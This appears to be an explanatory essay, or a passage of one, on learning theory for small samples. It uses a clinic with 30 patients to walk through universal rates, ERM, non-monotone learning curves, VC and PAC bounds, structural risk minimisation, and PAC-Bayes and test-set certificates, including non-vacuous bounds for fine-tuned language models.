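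Rules of the form "ill if the blood marker exceeds t", where t can be any real number, have a linear rate. The true cut lies between the highest healthy value and the lowest ill value in the records. If the marker is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the clinic cuts halfway between those two values, its average error is about 1/(2n) for n patients, or 1.7% with 30 patients and 0.8% with 60. Another learner might do better on this distribution, but every learner has some distribution on which its error falls no faster than linearly. By Devroye's theorem, the class of all possible predictors has arbitrarily slow rates.

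A guessing game separates the classes with exponential rates from the rest. An opponent names a case, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong, which is allowed as long as some predictor in the class fits all the labels declared so far. With real-valued cuts between 0 and 1, the game can last forever, because the opponent can name 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keep halving the interval that contains the cut. If the cuts and marker values are positive whole numbers, the learner can force the game to end by guessing "healthy" until the opponent first declares that wrong, which leaves only finitely many cuts. A diagram of the opponent's possible moves is called a Littlestone tree, and Bousquet and colleagues prove that a class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. A similar tree, in which each move presents a larger batch of cases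 than the last, separates linear from arbitrarily slow rates.

An exponential rate doesn't guarantee a clinic with 30 patients a low error, because C and c depend on the distribution. In the example with 1,000 rules, suppose the imperfect rules are all wrong at least 10% of the time. The bound on the average error is then 2.7% at 100 patients. If some are wrong only 1% of the time, the bound exceeds 100% at 100 patients and falls to 4.3% only at 1,000. The clinic doesn't know which case applies, since ε is a property of the distribution. Even a learner that answers "healthy" until it has a billion patients can have an exponential rate, because a large enough C makes the bound hold for the first billion.

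Error can fall exponentially under every distribution while the worst case over all distributions falls much more slowly. Suppose that either nobody is ill or exactly the patients with one rare pair of readings are ill. The learner answers "healthy" until it has seen an ill patient with those readings. If the readings do indicate illness and a fraction q of patients have them, the average error after n patients is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which falls exponentially for every q. But the q that gives the largest error shrinks as n grows. It is 1/31 with 30 patients, which gives an error of 1.2%, and 1/301 with 300, which gives 0.12%. The worst-case error therefore falls only in proportion to 1/n.

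Bousquet and colleagues argue that theory should study the individual learning curve, because in practice the data source stays fixed while the learner collects more data. Their argument is hard to dispute for a company that can keep collecting. A clinic that must decide at n = 30, however, does not know which curve it is on, but it can use the worst-case error at that sample size.

Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, ask whether one learner can do well by both standards when predicting numbers under squared error. For a finite list of predictors, a particular way of averaging them achieves both an exponential rate on each distribution and the best possible worst case at each n, while ERM achieves only the exponential rate. For countably infinite lists, they prove that a learner has to give up some of one to get more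 of the other.

### What ERM loses

These rates describe the best learner for each class, which need not be ERM. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) finds four possible rates for ERM, again assuming the class contains predictors with risk at or near zero. The additional rate is log(n)/n, slightly slower than linear.

| Hypothesis class | Best learner | ERM |
|---|---|---|
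| Any finite list of rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Cuts at whole numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n |
| Rules that call exactly one whole number "ill" | e^(−n) | log(n)/n |
| Straight lines on a chart of two measurements | 1/n | log(n)/n |
| Rules that call at least half of one block "ill", with blocks of 2, 4, 8, … cases | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow |

ERM can be slow because many predictors may fit the records equally well, and it may choose any of them. For example, suppose that each predictor calls patients ill at or above some whole-number cut, and that every patient is healthy. An ERM learner may put the cut just above the highest value it has seen, and will then be wrong about every patient with a higher value. The chance that a new patient exceeds all n earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1), or about 3% for n = 30, and on some distributions the error keeps returning to this order of magnitude. A better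 learner calls everyone healthy until it sees an ill patient, and from then on cuts at the lowest ill value it has seen. It makes no errors if everyone is healthy, and otherwise its error falls exponentially.

With the blocks, the damage can last much longer. If all patients are healthy, an ERM learner may pick a block of a billion cases and call every case in it "ill" except those it has seen. These labels fit the records until the learner has seen half the block. Hanneke and Xu's rates are for the worst learner that meets the definition of ERM, so a sensible version may do better. Hanneke and Xu also derive constants that do not depend on the distribution, but these apply only once n is large enough.

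The clinic's records are noisy, so none of its rules is likely to have a risk near zero. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) measure the excess risk over the best predictor in the class, without assuming that any rule has a risk near zero. Finite classes keep the exponential rate. For infinite classes that had an exponential rate, the excess now falls at a rate that can be arbitrarily close to exponential but doesn't reach it. For classes that had a linear rate, such as the straight lines, it falls faster than 1/√n, but by no guaranteed factor. For the remaining classes, it can still fall arbitrarily slowly. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), the excess of ERM over straight lines also falls faster than 1/√n, so a cleverer learner would not improve the rate for this class.

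### More patients, more errors

A rate is an upper bound on error, and error can sometimes rise as examples are added while staying below that bound. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, prove that a standard upper bound on the error of ERM falls steadily as n grows, but it does not follow that ERM improves steadily too, as they conclude.

A nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each new case the label of the closest stored example, can make more errors with two examples than with one. Suppose 10% of patients have a reading of exactly 0 and are ill, while the others are healthy and have readings spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000. The average error is 18% with one stored patient and 19.1% with two. The second patient makes it more likely that the training set includes an ill one, whose diagnosis the learner then copies to a large share of healthy people.

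*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2022) traces the rise in error with more data to a step that consistent learners need, which is splitting the data into smaller groups. Suppose patients fall into two equally large groups, with 10% of the first group ill and none of the second. The best rule is to call everyone healthy, which gives a Bayes risk of 5%. A learner that ignores the groups and takes a majority vote among three patients errs 5.65% of the time. If it instead votes separately in each group, with three patients in each, it makes no errors in the second group but errs 12.24% of the time in the first. Its overall error rises to 6.12%, even though it has twice as much data.

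Splitting the patients causes the harm, since a vote among all six (with ties settled by a coin toss) would err only 5.10% of the time. A vote among three patients is misleading only if at least two happen to be ill, which has a probability of 0.7% when 5% of patients are ill and 2.8% when 10% are. Splitting therefore doubles the proportion of ill patients in one group but nearly quadruples the chance of a misleading vote there. The split does even worse if the six patients fall into the groups at random instead of being divided evenly. The average error is then about 7.0%, assuming that the learner calls an empty group healthy.

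If a learner takes a majority vote within fixed groups, its average error never rises as n grows. But it is not consistent, because the true boundary may run through a group. To be consistent, it has to keep dividing the groups, and each division may raise the error. In 1996 Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi called a learner "smart" if its average error never rises with n on any distribution, and conjectured that no universally consistent learner is smart.

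Pestov refuted the conjecture by constructing such a learner. It updates its predictor only at certain sample sizes. At each update, it uses one batch of new examples to propose boundaries, a second to estimate the proportion of ill patients in each existing group, and a third to choose each group's prediction by majority vote. Dividing a group is risky when the proportion is near 0% or 100%, so the learner divides it only if the estimate is far enough from both. In the example above, it would leave the patients undivided as long as the required distance was more than 5 percentage points. The required distance shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually divides any group with mixed diagnoses. The batches grow fast enough to prevent each division from raising the average error.

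A smart learner, meaning one whose expected error never rises as examples are added, can still perform badly. Always answering "healthy" is smart, because its error never changes. Devroye's theorem applies to Pestov's learner as it does to any other, so its error may fall extremely slowly, and it keeps its error from rising by ignoring new patients between updates.

### Learning curves on real data

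These examples are artificial. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested whether real learning curves fall steadily, using a database of curves for 28 learners on 265 data sets. They trained each learner on 16 examples and then on training sets that grew by about 9% at a time, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. Their main analysis covers 72 data sets from a carefully selected collection.

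Yan and colleagues call a curve ill-behaved if the error rises at some point or the curve is not convex, meaning that improvement speeds up where it should slow down. To look for a rise, they find the pair of sample sizes between which the average error increases most, and test whether the increase is consistent across the 25 splits. A curve with many points has many pairs, and some will show a rise by chance, so they divide the 5% significance level by the number of pairs.

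About 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved, and 11.1% showed a significant rise. Up to 5% could be false alarms, so chance alone does not explain the result. In 7.1% of cases, the error at the largest sample size was still significantly higher than at a smaller one, although more data might have brought it down again. Standardising the measurements to the same average and spread reduced the ill-behaved share only to 11.2%.

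The share of ill-behaved curves varied widely between learners. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests (which combine many trees), 3.8% for nearest neighbours and 5.3% for logistic regression (which fits a straight boundary), but 27.9% for a neural network, 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Yan and colleagues leave most of the causes unexplained. They used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might remove some of the problems.

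Since theory does not supply the constants, a clinic might try to estimate its own learning curve by training on 10, 15 and 20 of its patients and extending the trend. Yan and colleagues found that a standard formula typically fitted curves where error rises at some point more than ten times worse, by squared error, than curves where it never rises. They also tested a popular shortcut for choosing a learner, which compares learners on small samples and discards the worst before moving to larger ones. It picked the best learner less often when the learners' curves tended to cross.

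### The peak where patients and measurements are equal in number

One kind of rise in error has a known cause. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates how the measurements vary together and uses this to draw a straight boundary between ill and healthy patients. It gives the most weight to combinations of measurements that vary little among patients with the same diagnosis, because even a small difference between the two groups then stands out. With 30 measurements and about 30 patients, some combinations happen to vary very little in the sample. LDA divides by these tiny variances, so chance patterns in the sample dominate the boundary and error rises.

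The estimated variances are accurate when there are far more patients than measurements. When there are far fewer, many combinations of measurements do not vary at all in the sample, and the usual version of the method ignores them, so it has fewer tiny variances to divide by. The error is therefore highest in between, and Yan and colleagues found that it peaked for LDA when the number of patients roughly equaled the number of measurements. A clinic near this peak might improve its rule by leaving out some patients' data, though leaving out measurements would usually be more sensible.

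In a related problem, the clinic wants to describe how d measurements vary together among its patients. It assumes a bell-shaped distribution with a known average and fits it by maximum likelihood, choosing the distribution that makes the data most probable. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) gives an exact formula for the average excess loss, a measure of how much less probable new patients are under the fitted distribution than under the true one. With n patients, the loss is infinite up to n = d + 1, and it is very large just above that point because the formula contains the term nd/(n − d − 1). From there on, each additional patient lowers the average loss, but by less than the one before. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved that the curve falls steadily, which had been an open question since 2019.

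The formula also lets us compare two limits with the true excess loss at n = 30. The usual limit keeps d fixed while n grows, and gives an excess loss of about d(d + 1)/(4n). The other lets both grow with d/n fixed. The loss per measurement then approaches a positive constant, which grows without bound as d/n approaches 1.

| 30 patients | Exact excess loss | Limit with d fixed | Limit with d/n fixed |
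|---|---|---|---|
| 2 measurements | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 20 measurements | 18.6 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

With 2 measurements, the usual limit is the better approximation. With 20 measurements, the usual limit is too small by a factor of five, while the alternative is off by about a sixth. The clinic can choose between them before looking at any diagnoses, because it knows both n and d.

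## Guarantees that hold at a stated sample size

The main reply to Sapir's objection is that much of learning theory does not take a limit as the sample grows. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) bases its small-sample methods on finite-sample guarantees, which are inequalities that hold at n = 30 as well as at n = 3 million. But at n = 30 such an inequality can be too weak to help a clinic.

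### A thousand rules and thirty patients

The simplest guarantee starts from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a rule f that the clinic fixed before looking at its records,

P(|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives 0.25 at n = 30. If the clinic tests one textbook rule on its 30 patients, then with at least 95% probability, the empirical risk will be within 25 percentage points of the true risk.

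To cover a rule that the clinic picks because it did well on the records, suppose the clinic has a list of M rules. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance that any rule on the list has a gap larger than ε is therefore at most 2M·e^(−2nε²). ERM picks some rule from the list, so the bound holds for its choice too. With a failure rate of δ, the largest gap is at most

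ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

For 1,000 rules and δ = 5%, the gap is 0.42 at n = 30 and 0.073 at n = 1,000. For the 303 records in the heart disease data set Sapir uses as an example, it is 0.13. Longer lists of rules widen the gap only a little, because M enters only through its logarithm. With a million rules, the gap at n = 30 is 0.54.

The same bound limits how much higher the true risk of ERM's rule can be than that of the best rule on the list. The true risk of ERM's rule is at most ε above its empirical risk. That empirical risk is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most ε above the best rule's true risk. The gap in true risk between the two rules is therefore at most 2ε. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the clinic needs ε = 0.05, which takes about 2,120 patients.

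For a rule that makes 3 mistakes on the 30 patients, the bound on the true risk is 10% + 42% = 52%. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it is true but gives no information, such as a bound of 100% on an error rate. A bound of 52% is no more useful in practice, since tossing a coin gives an error rate of 50%.

The clinic can conclude more if some rule fits all 30 records. A rule with a true risk above ε fits them all with a probability below (1 − ε)³⁰. The probability that any such rule on the list of 1,000 does so is at most 1,000 times this, which is 5% when ε = 0.28. So with a probability of at least 95%, every rule on the list that makes no mistakes on the records has a true risk of at most 28%. For a list of 20 rules, the limit on true risk is 18%. These guarantees are useful for a sample of 30 patients, but they require a short list and a perfect fit.

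### Infinitely many lines, 872 ways to split the patients

There are infinitely many straight lines on a chart of two measurements, so the bound for a finite list does not apply to them. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got around this by counting the ways a class can split the data. Two lines that put the same patients on the "ill" side make the same mistakes on the records, so they count as one. Lines can divide n patients into an ill and a healthy group in at most n² − n + 2 ways. For 30 patients that is 872, out of about a billion ways to label them.

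This deals with the empirical risk, but a line's true risk also depends on patients outside the sample. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, the proof replaces the true risk with the error on an imaginary second sample of n patients, called a ghost sample. If a line's empirical risk is far from its true risk, it will probably also be far from its error on the ghost sample. The proof now involves only 2n patients, and lines can split 60 patients in at most 3,542 ways, so the union bound can be applied to those splits. The clinic never has to collect the ghost sample, but using one in the proof makes the constants in the bound worse.

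The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, summarises this count as the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Lines can label three patients at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label four patients in every possible way. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one patient lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates that patient from the others. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

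The VC dimension need not equal the number of adjustable parameters. Vapnik gives the example of rules that predict "ill" wherever sin(αx) is positive. These rules have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of splits grows no faster than a multiple of n^d, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new patient.

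Vapnik's bound for such a class holds for every distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between true and empirical risk is, for all predictors in the class at once, at most

√( (d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

For lines and δ = 5%, this is 0.74 at n = 30 and 0.16 at n = 1,000. It falls to 0.1 at about 3,020 patients. The clinic's guarantee is thus even weaker for lines than for the list of 1,000 rules.

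### What the required sample size may depend on

A class of predictors has the uniform convergence property if, for every margin ε and failure rate δ, there is a number N such that, given N or more examples from any distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between training error and true error is at most ε for all predictors in the class. "Uniform" means that the same N works for every predictor and every distribution. The idea goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *Uniform convergence of relative frequencies* (1971), which studied the largest difference between frequency and probability over a whole class of events.

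Leslie Valiant introduced a closely related notion in 1984. A class is PAC learnable, short for "probably approximately correct", if some learner comes within ε of the best predictor in the class with a probability of at least 1 − δ, once it has N examples. Again N may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. (Valiant's original version assumed that the class contains a perfect predictor and also limited the learner's computing time.)

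By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, three conditions are equivalent for a class of predictors with two labels: it has the uniform convergence property, it is PAC learnable, and its VC dimension is finite. ERM is a successful learner for any such class. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) gives an explicit sample size for the case where some predictor in the class is perfect. Any learner whose predictor fits all the examples has a true risk of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if n is at least the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε), where d is the class's VC dimension. For lines (d = 3), a 10% error and 95% confidence, this comes to 1,686 patients.

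The no-free-lunch argument shows that the dependence on VC dimension is unavoidable. Suppose a class can label 60 equally likely types of patient in every possible way. A sample of 30 patients misses about 60% of the types on average, so every learner has an average error of at least about 30% on some labelling, even though the class contains a perfect rule. If the VC dimension is infinite, the same argument works for any sample size n, using 2n types, so no N is large enough. Devroye and Lugosi derive lower bounds of this kind that hold for every learner.

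Nonuniform learning falls between PAC learning and consistency, and lets N also depend on the predictor that the learner has to match. For example, the class of boundaries given by polynomials of any degree has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. But whatever the distribution, some number of patients is enough to do almost as well as any given line, and a larger number is enough for any given cubic curve. Sterkenburg cites the general result that a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes that each have finite VC dimension. He also proves that ERM cannot nonuniformly learn a class of infinite VC dimension.

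| Guarantee | What the required n may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | margin and failure rate | straight lines |
| Nonuniform learning | also the predictor to match | polynomial boundaries of every degree |
| Universal consistency | also the distribution | nearest neighbours, with k growing slowly |

Only PAC learning lets the clinic work out in advance how many patients it needs, because the clinic does not know which polynomial is best or what distribution its patients come from. Consistency does not require a finite VC dimension, since even the Memorize algorithm, which only stores its examples, is consistent when the set of possible cases is countable.

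### A method that changes with the sample size

Vapnik regards ERM as a method for large samples, and he calls a sample small if n divided by the VC dimension of the hypothesis class is below about 20. The clinic's 30 patients are a small sample for learning a line, which has a VC dimension of 3 and so a ratio of 10, but not for learning a single cut of the form "ill if the blood marker exceeds t", which has a VC dimension of 1 and so a ratio of 30. The figure of 20 is only a rule of thumb. At 60 patients, the ratio for lines reaches 20, but Vapnik's own bound still allows a gap of 55 points.

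Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation (SRM) for small samples in 1974. Before seeing the data, the clinic arranges several classes in order, each containing the one before, and divides the failure rate δ among them. It then finds the predictor with the lowest empirical risk in each class and adds the class's bound on the gap to that risk as a penalty. It chooses the predictor with the lowest total.

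Suppose the clinic considers straight lines, with a VC dimension of 3, and boundaries given by quadratic equations, such as ellipses and parabolas, with a VC dimension of 6. It allots half of its 5% failure rate to each. Vapnik's formula gives these penalties, in percentage points:

| Patients | Penalty for lines | Penalty for quadratic curves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 91 | 16 |
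| 1,000 | 17 | 21 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

With 30 patients, SRM chooses a curve only if the curve classifies at least five more records correctly than the best line. If a curve lowers the empirical risk by 7 percentage points, SRM keeps the line at 30 patients and switches to the curve at 1,000. SRM bases this switch on the data and a bound that holds at the given sample size, rather than on an arbitrary sample size that a clinic might choose.

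The penalties at n = 30 are vacuous as guarantees, but SRM can still use the difference between them to choose a class. How well it chooses depends on the penalty formula. If the formula exaggerates the risk of overfitting, SRM will keep choosing lines even after the sample is large enough to justify a more complex class.

Sterkenburg defends SRM as a strategy that does not require the truth to be simple. Its guarantee holds even if the best boundary is complicated, though the method then needs more data to find it. The theory does not determine how to order the classes, and a clinic that ordered them differently would get a guarantee of the same form. But the clinic has to choose the order before seeing the data. If it first drew a curve through all 30 records and then declared that curve a class of its own, with a tiny penalty, the bound would not apply.

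One useful way to order classes is by margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest patient. With 500 measurements, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of 501, which is far too high for 30 patients. If all the records lie within a distance of 1 from some central point, and the clinic considers only boundaries with a margin of at least 0.5, the VC dimension is at most 17, however many measurements there are, according to a formula that von Luxburg and Schölkopf give. The support vector machine is based on this idea. Thirty patients are still a small sample by Vapnik's definition.

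### How much of the weakness is real

A guarantee can be weak because 30 patients are too few to learn from reliably, or because the proof overestimates the possible error. For the list of 1,000 rules, most of the weakness comes from the small sample. If all 1,000 rules just toss coins, there is a 15% chance that the best one gets at least 25 of the 30 diagnoses right, a gap of at least 33 points from its true accuracy of 50%. Any bound that holds 95% of the time for every list of 1,000 rules must therefore allow a gap of at least 33 points. The simple bound allows 42, so a better proof could lower it by at most about 9 points.

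The bound for lines appears to be much looser. Suppose the diagnoses are coin tosses unrelated to the measurements, a case where overfitting is likely. Lines can split the 30 patients in at most 872 ways, and the chance that any of these splits gets more than 25 diagnoses right is below 3%. ERM's empirical risk will therefore almost always be within 33 points of its true risk of 50%, whereas Vapnik's formula gives a bound of 74 points. The gap might be larger for other distributions, so this comparison does not prove that a 33-point bound would always hold.

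Suppose the clinic wants to estimate, for every value of the blood marker at once, what proportion of patients lie below it. This class of events has a VC dimension of 1, and Vapnik's formula allows an error of 56 points at n = 30. The exact figure is 24 points, according to standard tables based on work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov in the 1930s. Vapnik uses this case to judge progress on a constant in the bounds. The larger the constant, the fewer examples are needed. It rose from 1/8 in 1968 to 1/4 by 1979 and 1 by 1991, which cut the required sample size roughly eightfold. Its exact value in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov case is 2.

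Researchers have complained about these numbers for almost as long as machine learning has used them. Holden and Niranjan (1994) called the early sample-size predictions "rather impractical", though they thought newer results that took the particular learning algorithm into account had begun to help. The bounds are pessimistic mainly because they have to hold for the worst distribution and the worst predictor in the class, and better constants would not change that. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that sensible learners tend not to pick the worst predictor, and that the worst distributions may never occur in practice.

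Rademacher complexity, an alternative to VC dimension, measures how well a class can fit labels assigned by coin toss to cases from the actual distribution. If lines fit such labels poorly on patients like the clinic's, the guarantee improves. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report that Rademacher bounds are usually much sharper than VC bounds.

All these guarantees are relative to the class, so even the best line may be poor. Unlike consistency, uniform convergence helps the clinic notice this. If the best line misplaces 30% of 1,000 patients, with 95% confidence no line has a true risk below about 13%, and the clinic should try another class if it needs a lower risk. With 30 patients, the margin is 74 points, which is too wide for any such conclusion. The guarantees also require i.i.d. examples, so a clinic that recorded only severe cases would get a bound on its error for severe cases only.

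Sapir's complaint about "95% probability" also applies here. Sterkenburg agrees that such a guarantee concerns the procedure before anyone draws the sample, and that applying it to the rule learned from a particular sample takes a further step. One can reason that either the gap is small or something rare has happened, and dismiss the rare event. Or one can adopt a policy of trusting such bounds, knowing that it will mislead in at most 5% of cases. Statisticians justify ordinary confidence intervals in the same two ways, so someone who rejects both would have to reject much of statistics as well as learning theory.

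### Bounds for large neural networks

The classical bounds are weakest for neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable parameters. A network with only a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. The bound for a finite list would require about 550 million examples to bring the gap down to 10 points, and proportionally more for larger networks. In practice, networks often do well on new cases with far fewer examples, and these bounds do not explain why.

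One response is to choose from a smaller class, for example by keeping a language model's parameters fixed and searching for a good prompt, the text that instructs the model. But there are still many possible prompts. If a prompt consists of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the finite-list bound allows a gap of 33 points with 1,000 examples and is vacuous with 30. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which give some predictors more weight than others in advance. The bound is tighter if the favoured prompts turn out to work well.

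Another approach bases the bound on a count of active features instead of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using about 24,000 active features. With 200,000 calibration examples, the bound on the model's average loss in predicting the next token is 14.84 bits, which is only just non-vacuous because random guessing gives 15.62. Random guessing is equivalent to choosing among about 50,000 equally likely tokens, and the bound reduces that to about 29,000. The measured loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to about 165. With 32,000 calibration examples, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

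Much tighter bounds now exist for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies models trained with rewards for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming. Its bound refines the one for a finite list. If a file of C bits can describe the change to the model, there are at most 2^C possible changes, and the bound does not depend on how many billions of parameters the base model has. With 10,000 training problems, the main term of the bound is about 6 percentage points for a change of 100 bits, but the bound is vacuous for a change of a million bits.

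It is hard to make the change that small without losing its benefit. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune a model in the usual way. They then train a second model to imitate the first while adjusting very few numbers, sometimes only one, and round those numbers off. The second model keeps 84–97% of the first's performance, and its changes are on average 14,796 times more compressible. Across four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and exceeds the base model's accuracy by 9–51%.

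The guarantee covers only the compressed model, not the original, and assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. The base model must also be independent of the training problems. If it had already been trained on them, the list of possible models would depend on the sample, and the union bound would fail for the same reason it fails when a clinic fits a curve to its records and then treats that curve as its hypothesis class.

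## Bounds and error bars from a few dozen examples

The clinic can prove much more about a rule it fixed in advance and tested on new patients than about one it picked for doing well on its records. With 20 to 100 patients, the choice of formula also matters, because approximations that are harmless at n = 10,000 can double a bound or give an error bar of zero width.

### Thirty held-out patients and no mistakes

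Suppose the clinic tests a rule from another hospital on 30 of its own patients, and every diagnosis is right. If the rule's true risk is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% at p = 9.5% and is lower for any larger p. The clinic can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 9.5%. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a looser bound of 22% from the same result.

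If the rule makes some mistakes, the same reasoning leads to the exact binomial bound, which is the largest true risk at which the chance of so few mistakes is still at least 5%. A popular shortcut, the Chernoff bound, avoids adding up binomial probabilities. It relies on a measure of the distance between an observed error rate q and a true one p,

kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

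and its upper limit is the largest p for which kl(q, p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the failure rate.

| Mistakes on 30 patients | Exact binomial | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 28.2% | 32.3% |

Hoeffding's bound is the loosest because it assumes every rule's results vary as much as fair coin tosses, when the results of a rule that is nearly always right vary much less. The 9.5% limit is high because the sample is small, not because the proof is loose, since a rule with that true risk gets 30 patients in a row right 5% of the time. To lower the limit to 5%, the clinic would need 59 patients without a mistake, and to lower it to 1%, it would need 299.

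### The cost of setting patients aside

A clinic with no outside rule has to learn one from the same 30 patients. If it trains on 15 and tests on the other 15, a perfect score gives a limit of 18%, but a rule with a true risk of 10% gets all 15 right only 21% of the time. A single mistake raises the limit to 28%. The rule will probably also be worse, because the clinic learned it from half the data.

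The union bound gave the same limit of 18% for a rule that is chosen from a list of 20 and fits all 30 records. At 95% confidence, choosing among 20 rules raises the limit exactly as much as halving the number of patients. With a longer list, a perfect score on 15 held-out patients gives a lower limit than the union bound. But if the clinic tries several rules on those 15 patients and keeps the best, the limit must again account for the number of rules tried.

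### PAC-Bayes: learning and certifying on the same patients

PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from work by David McAllester in the late 1990s, refine the bound for a list. Before seeing the data, the clinic spreads a total weight of 1 over its rules. This is the prior, P. After seeing the data it chooses new weights, the posterior Q, in any way it likes. To diagnose a patient, it draws a rule at random according to Q. (Despite the names, Q need not come from Bayes' theorem.)

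The price of learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h)·ln(Q(h)/P(h)), where the sum runs over all rules h. It is zero if the weights have not changed, and large if Q favours rules to which P gave little weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

kl(Rₙ(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where Rₙ(Q) and R(Q) are the average empirical and true risk of a rule drawn from Q.

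If the clinic gives 1,000 rules equal prior weight and then puts all the posterior weight on one that makes 3 mistakes on the 30 patients, the divergence is ln 1,000 = 6.9 and the bound is 53%. If 100 of the rules make 3 mistakes each and the clinic spreads the posterior weight evenly over them, the divergence falls to ln 10 = 2.3 and the bound to 42%. Giving the single rule a prior weight of 10% would also lower the bound to 42%. The bound is therefore lower when the prior favors a rule that turns out to do well, or when the posterior is spread over many rules that do equally well.

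Even with no learning, so that Q equals P, 3 mistakes in 30 examples give a PAC-Bayes bound of 36%, compared with 28% from the Chernoff bound. The difference comes from the factor 2√n, which hardly matters in a large sample. John Langford asked in 2002 whether the factor is necessary, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still treats the question as open. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the KL divergence, which makes the bound strictly tighter.

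Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested how tight these bounds could get with 30 to 60 examples. They generated artificial problems in which each example had a single measurement and one of two labels. They trained neural networks on 80,000 of these problems to find the learning method, the prior and, in some cases, the form of the bound that minimised the average bound. They did the same for learners that hold out a test set, then compared the two sets of bounds on 1,024 new problems at 90% confidence.

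The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound from a test set. They used 40% of the examples to set the prior, which is valid if the bound counts mistakes only on the rest. But the exact binomial bound was tighter than all of them when the learner trained on 40% of the examples and tested on the other 60%. Foong and colleagues helped explain this by proving that, on average, no bound from the usual PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter than a formula that reduces to the Chernoff bound when Q equals P. The Chernoff bound is itself looser than the exact binomial bound.

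However, the learner with the best certificate was not the best predictor. With 30 examples, the learner behind the exact bound had trained on only 12, and its true risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner with the same split. A clinic that must satisfy a regulator might still prefer it for its certificate, but patients would be better off with the PAC-Bayes learner. These were very simple artificial problems, so the factor of two may not hold for real ones.

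PAC-Bayes bounds can also work for large neural networks with about 100 examples, provided that very little is left to learn. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) averaged the parameters of several networks already trained on other tasks, learning only the weights of the average. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, their best bound on the error was 31%, and the measured error was 12%. For Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they report bounds of 36% to 92% on 15 tasks, excluding the tasks where merging did not help.

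Kim and colleagues found that their bounds were usually tighter than those from training on half the examples and testing on the other half. However, they describe the test-set bound as a Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact binomial bound. If a model trained on 50 of the digit images made 6 mistakes on the other 50, the exact upper bound on its error rate would be 24%, even at 97.5% confidence.

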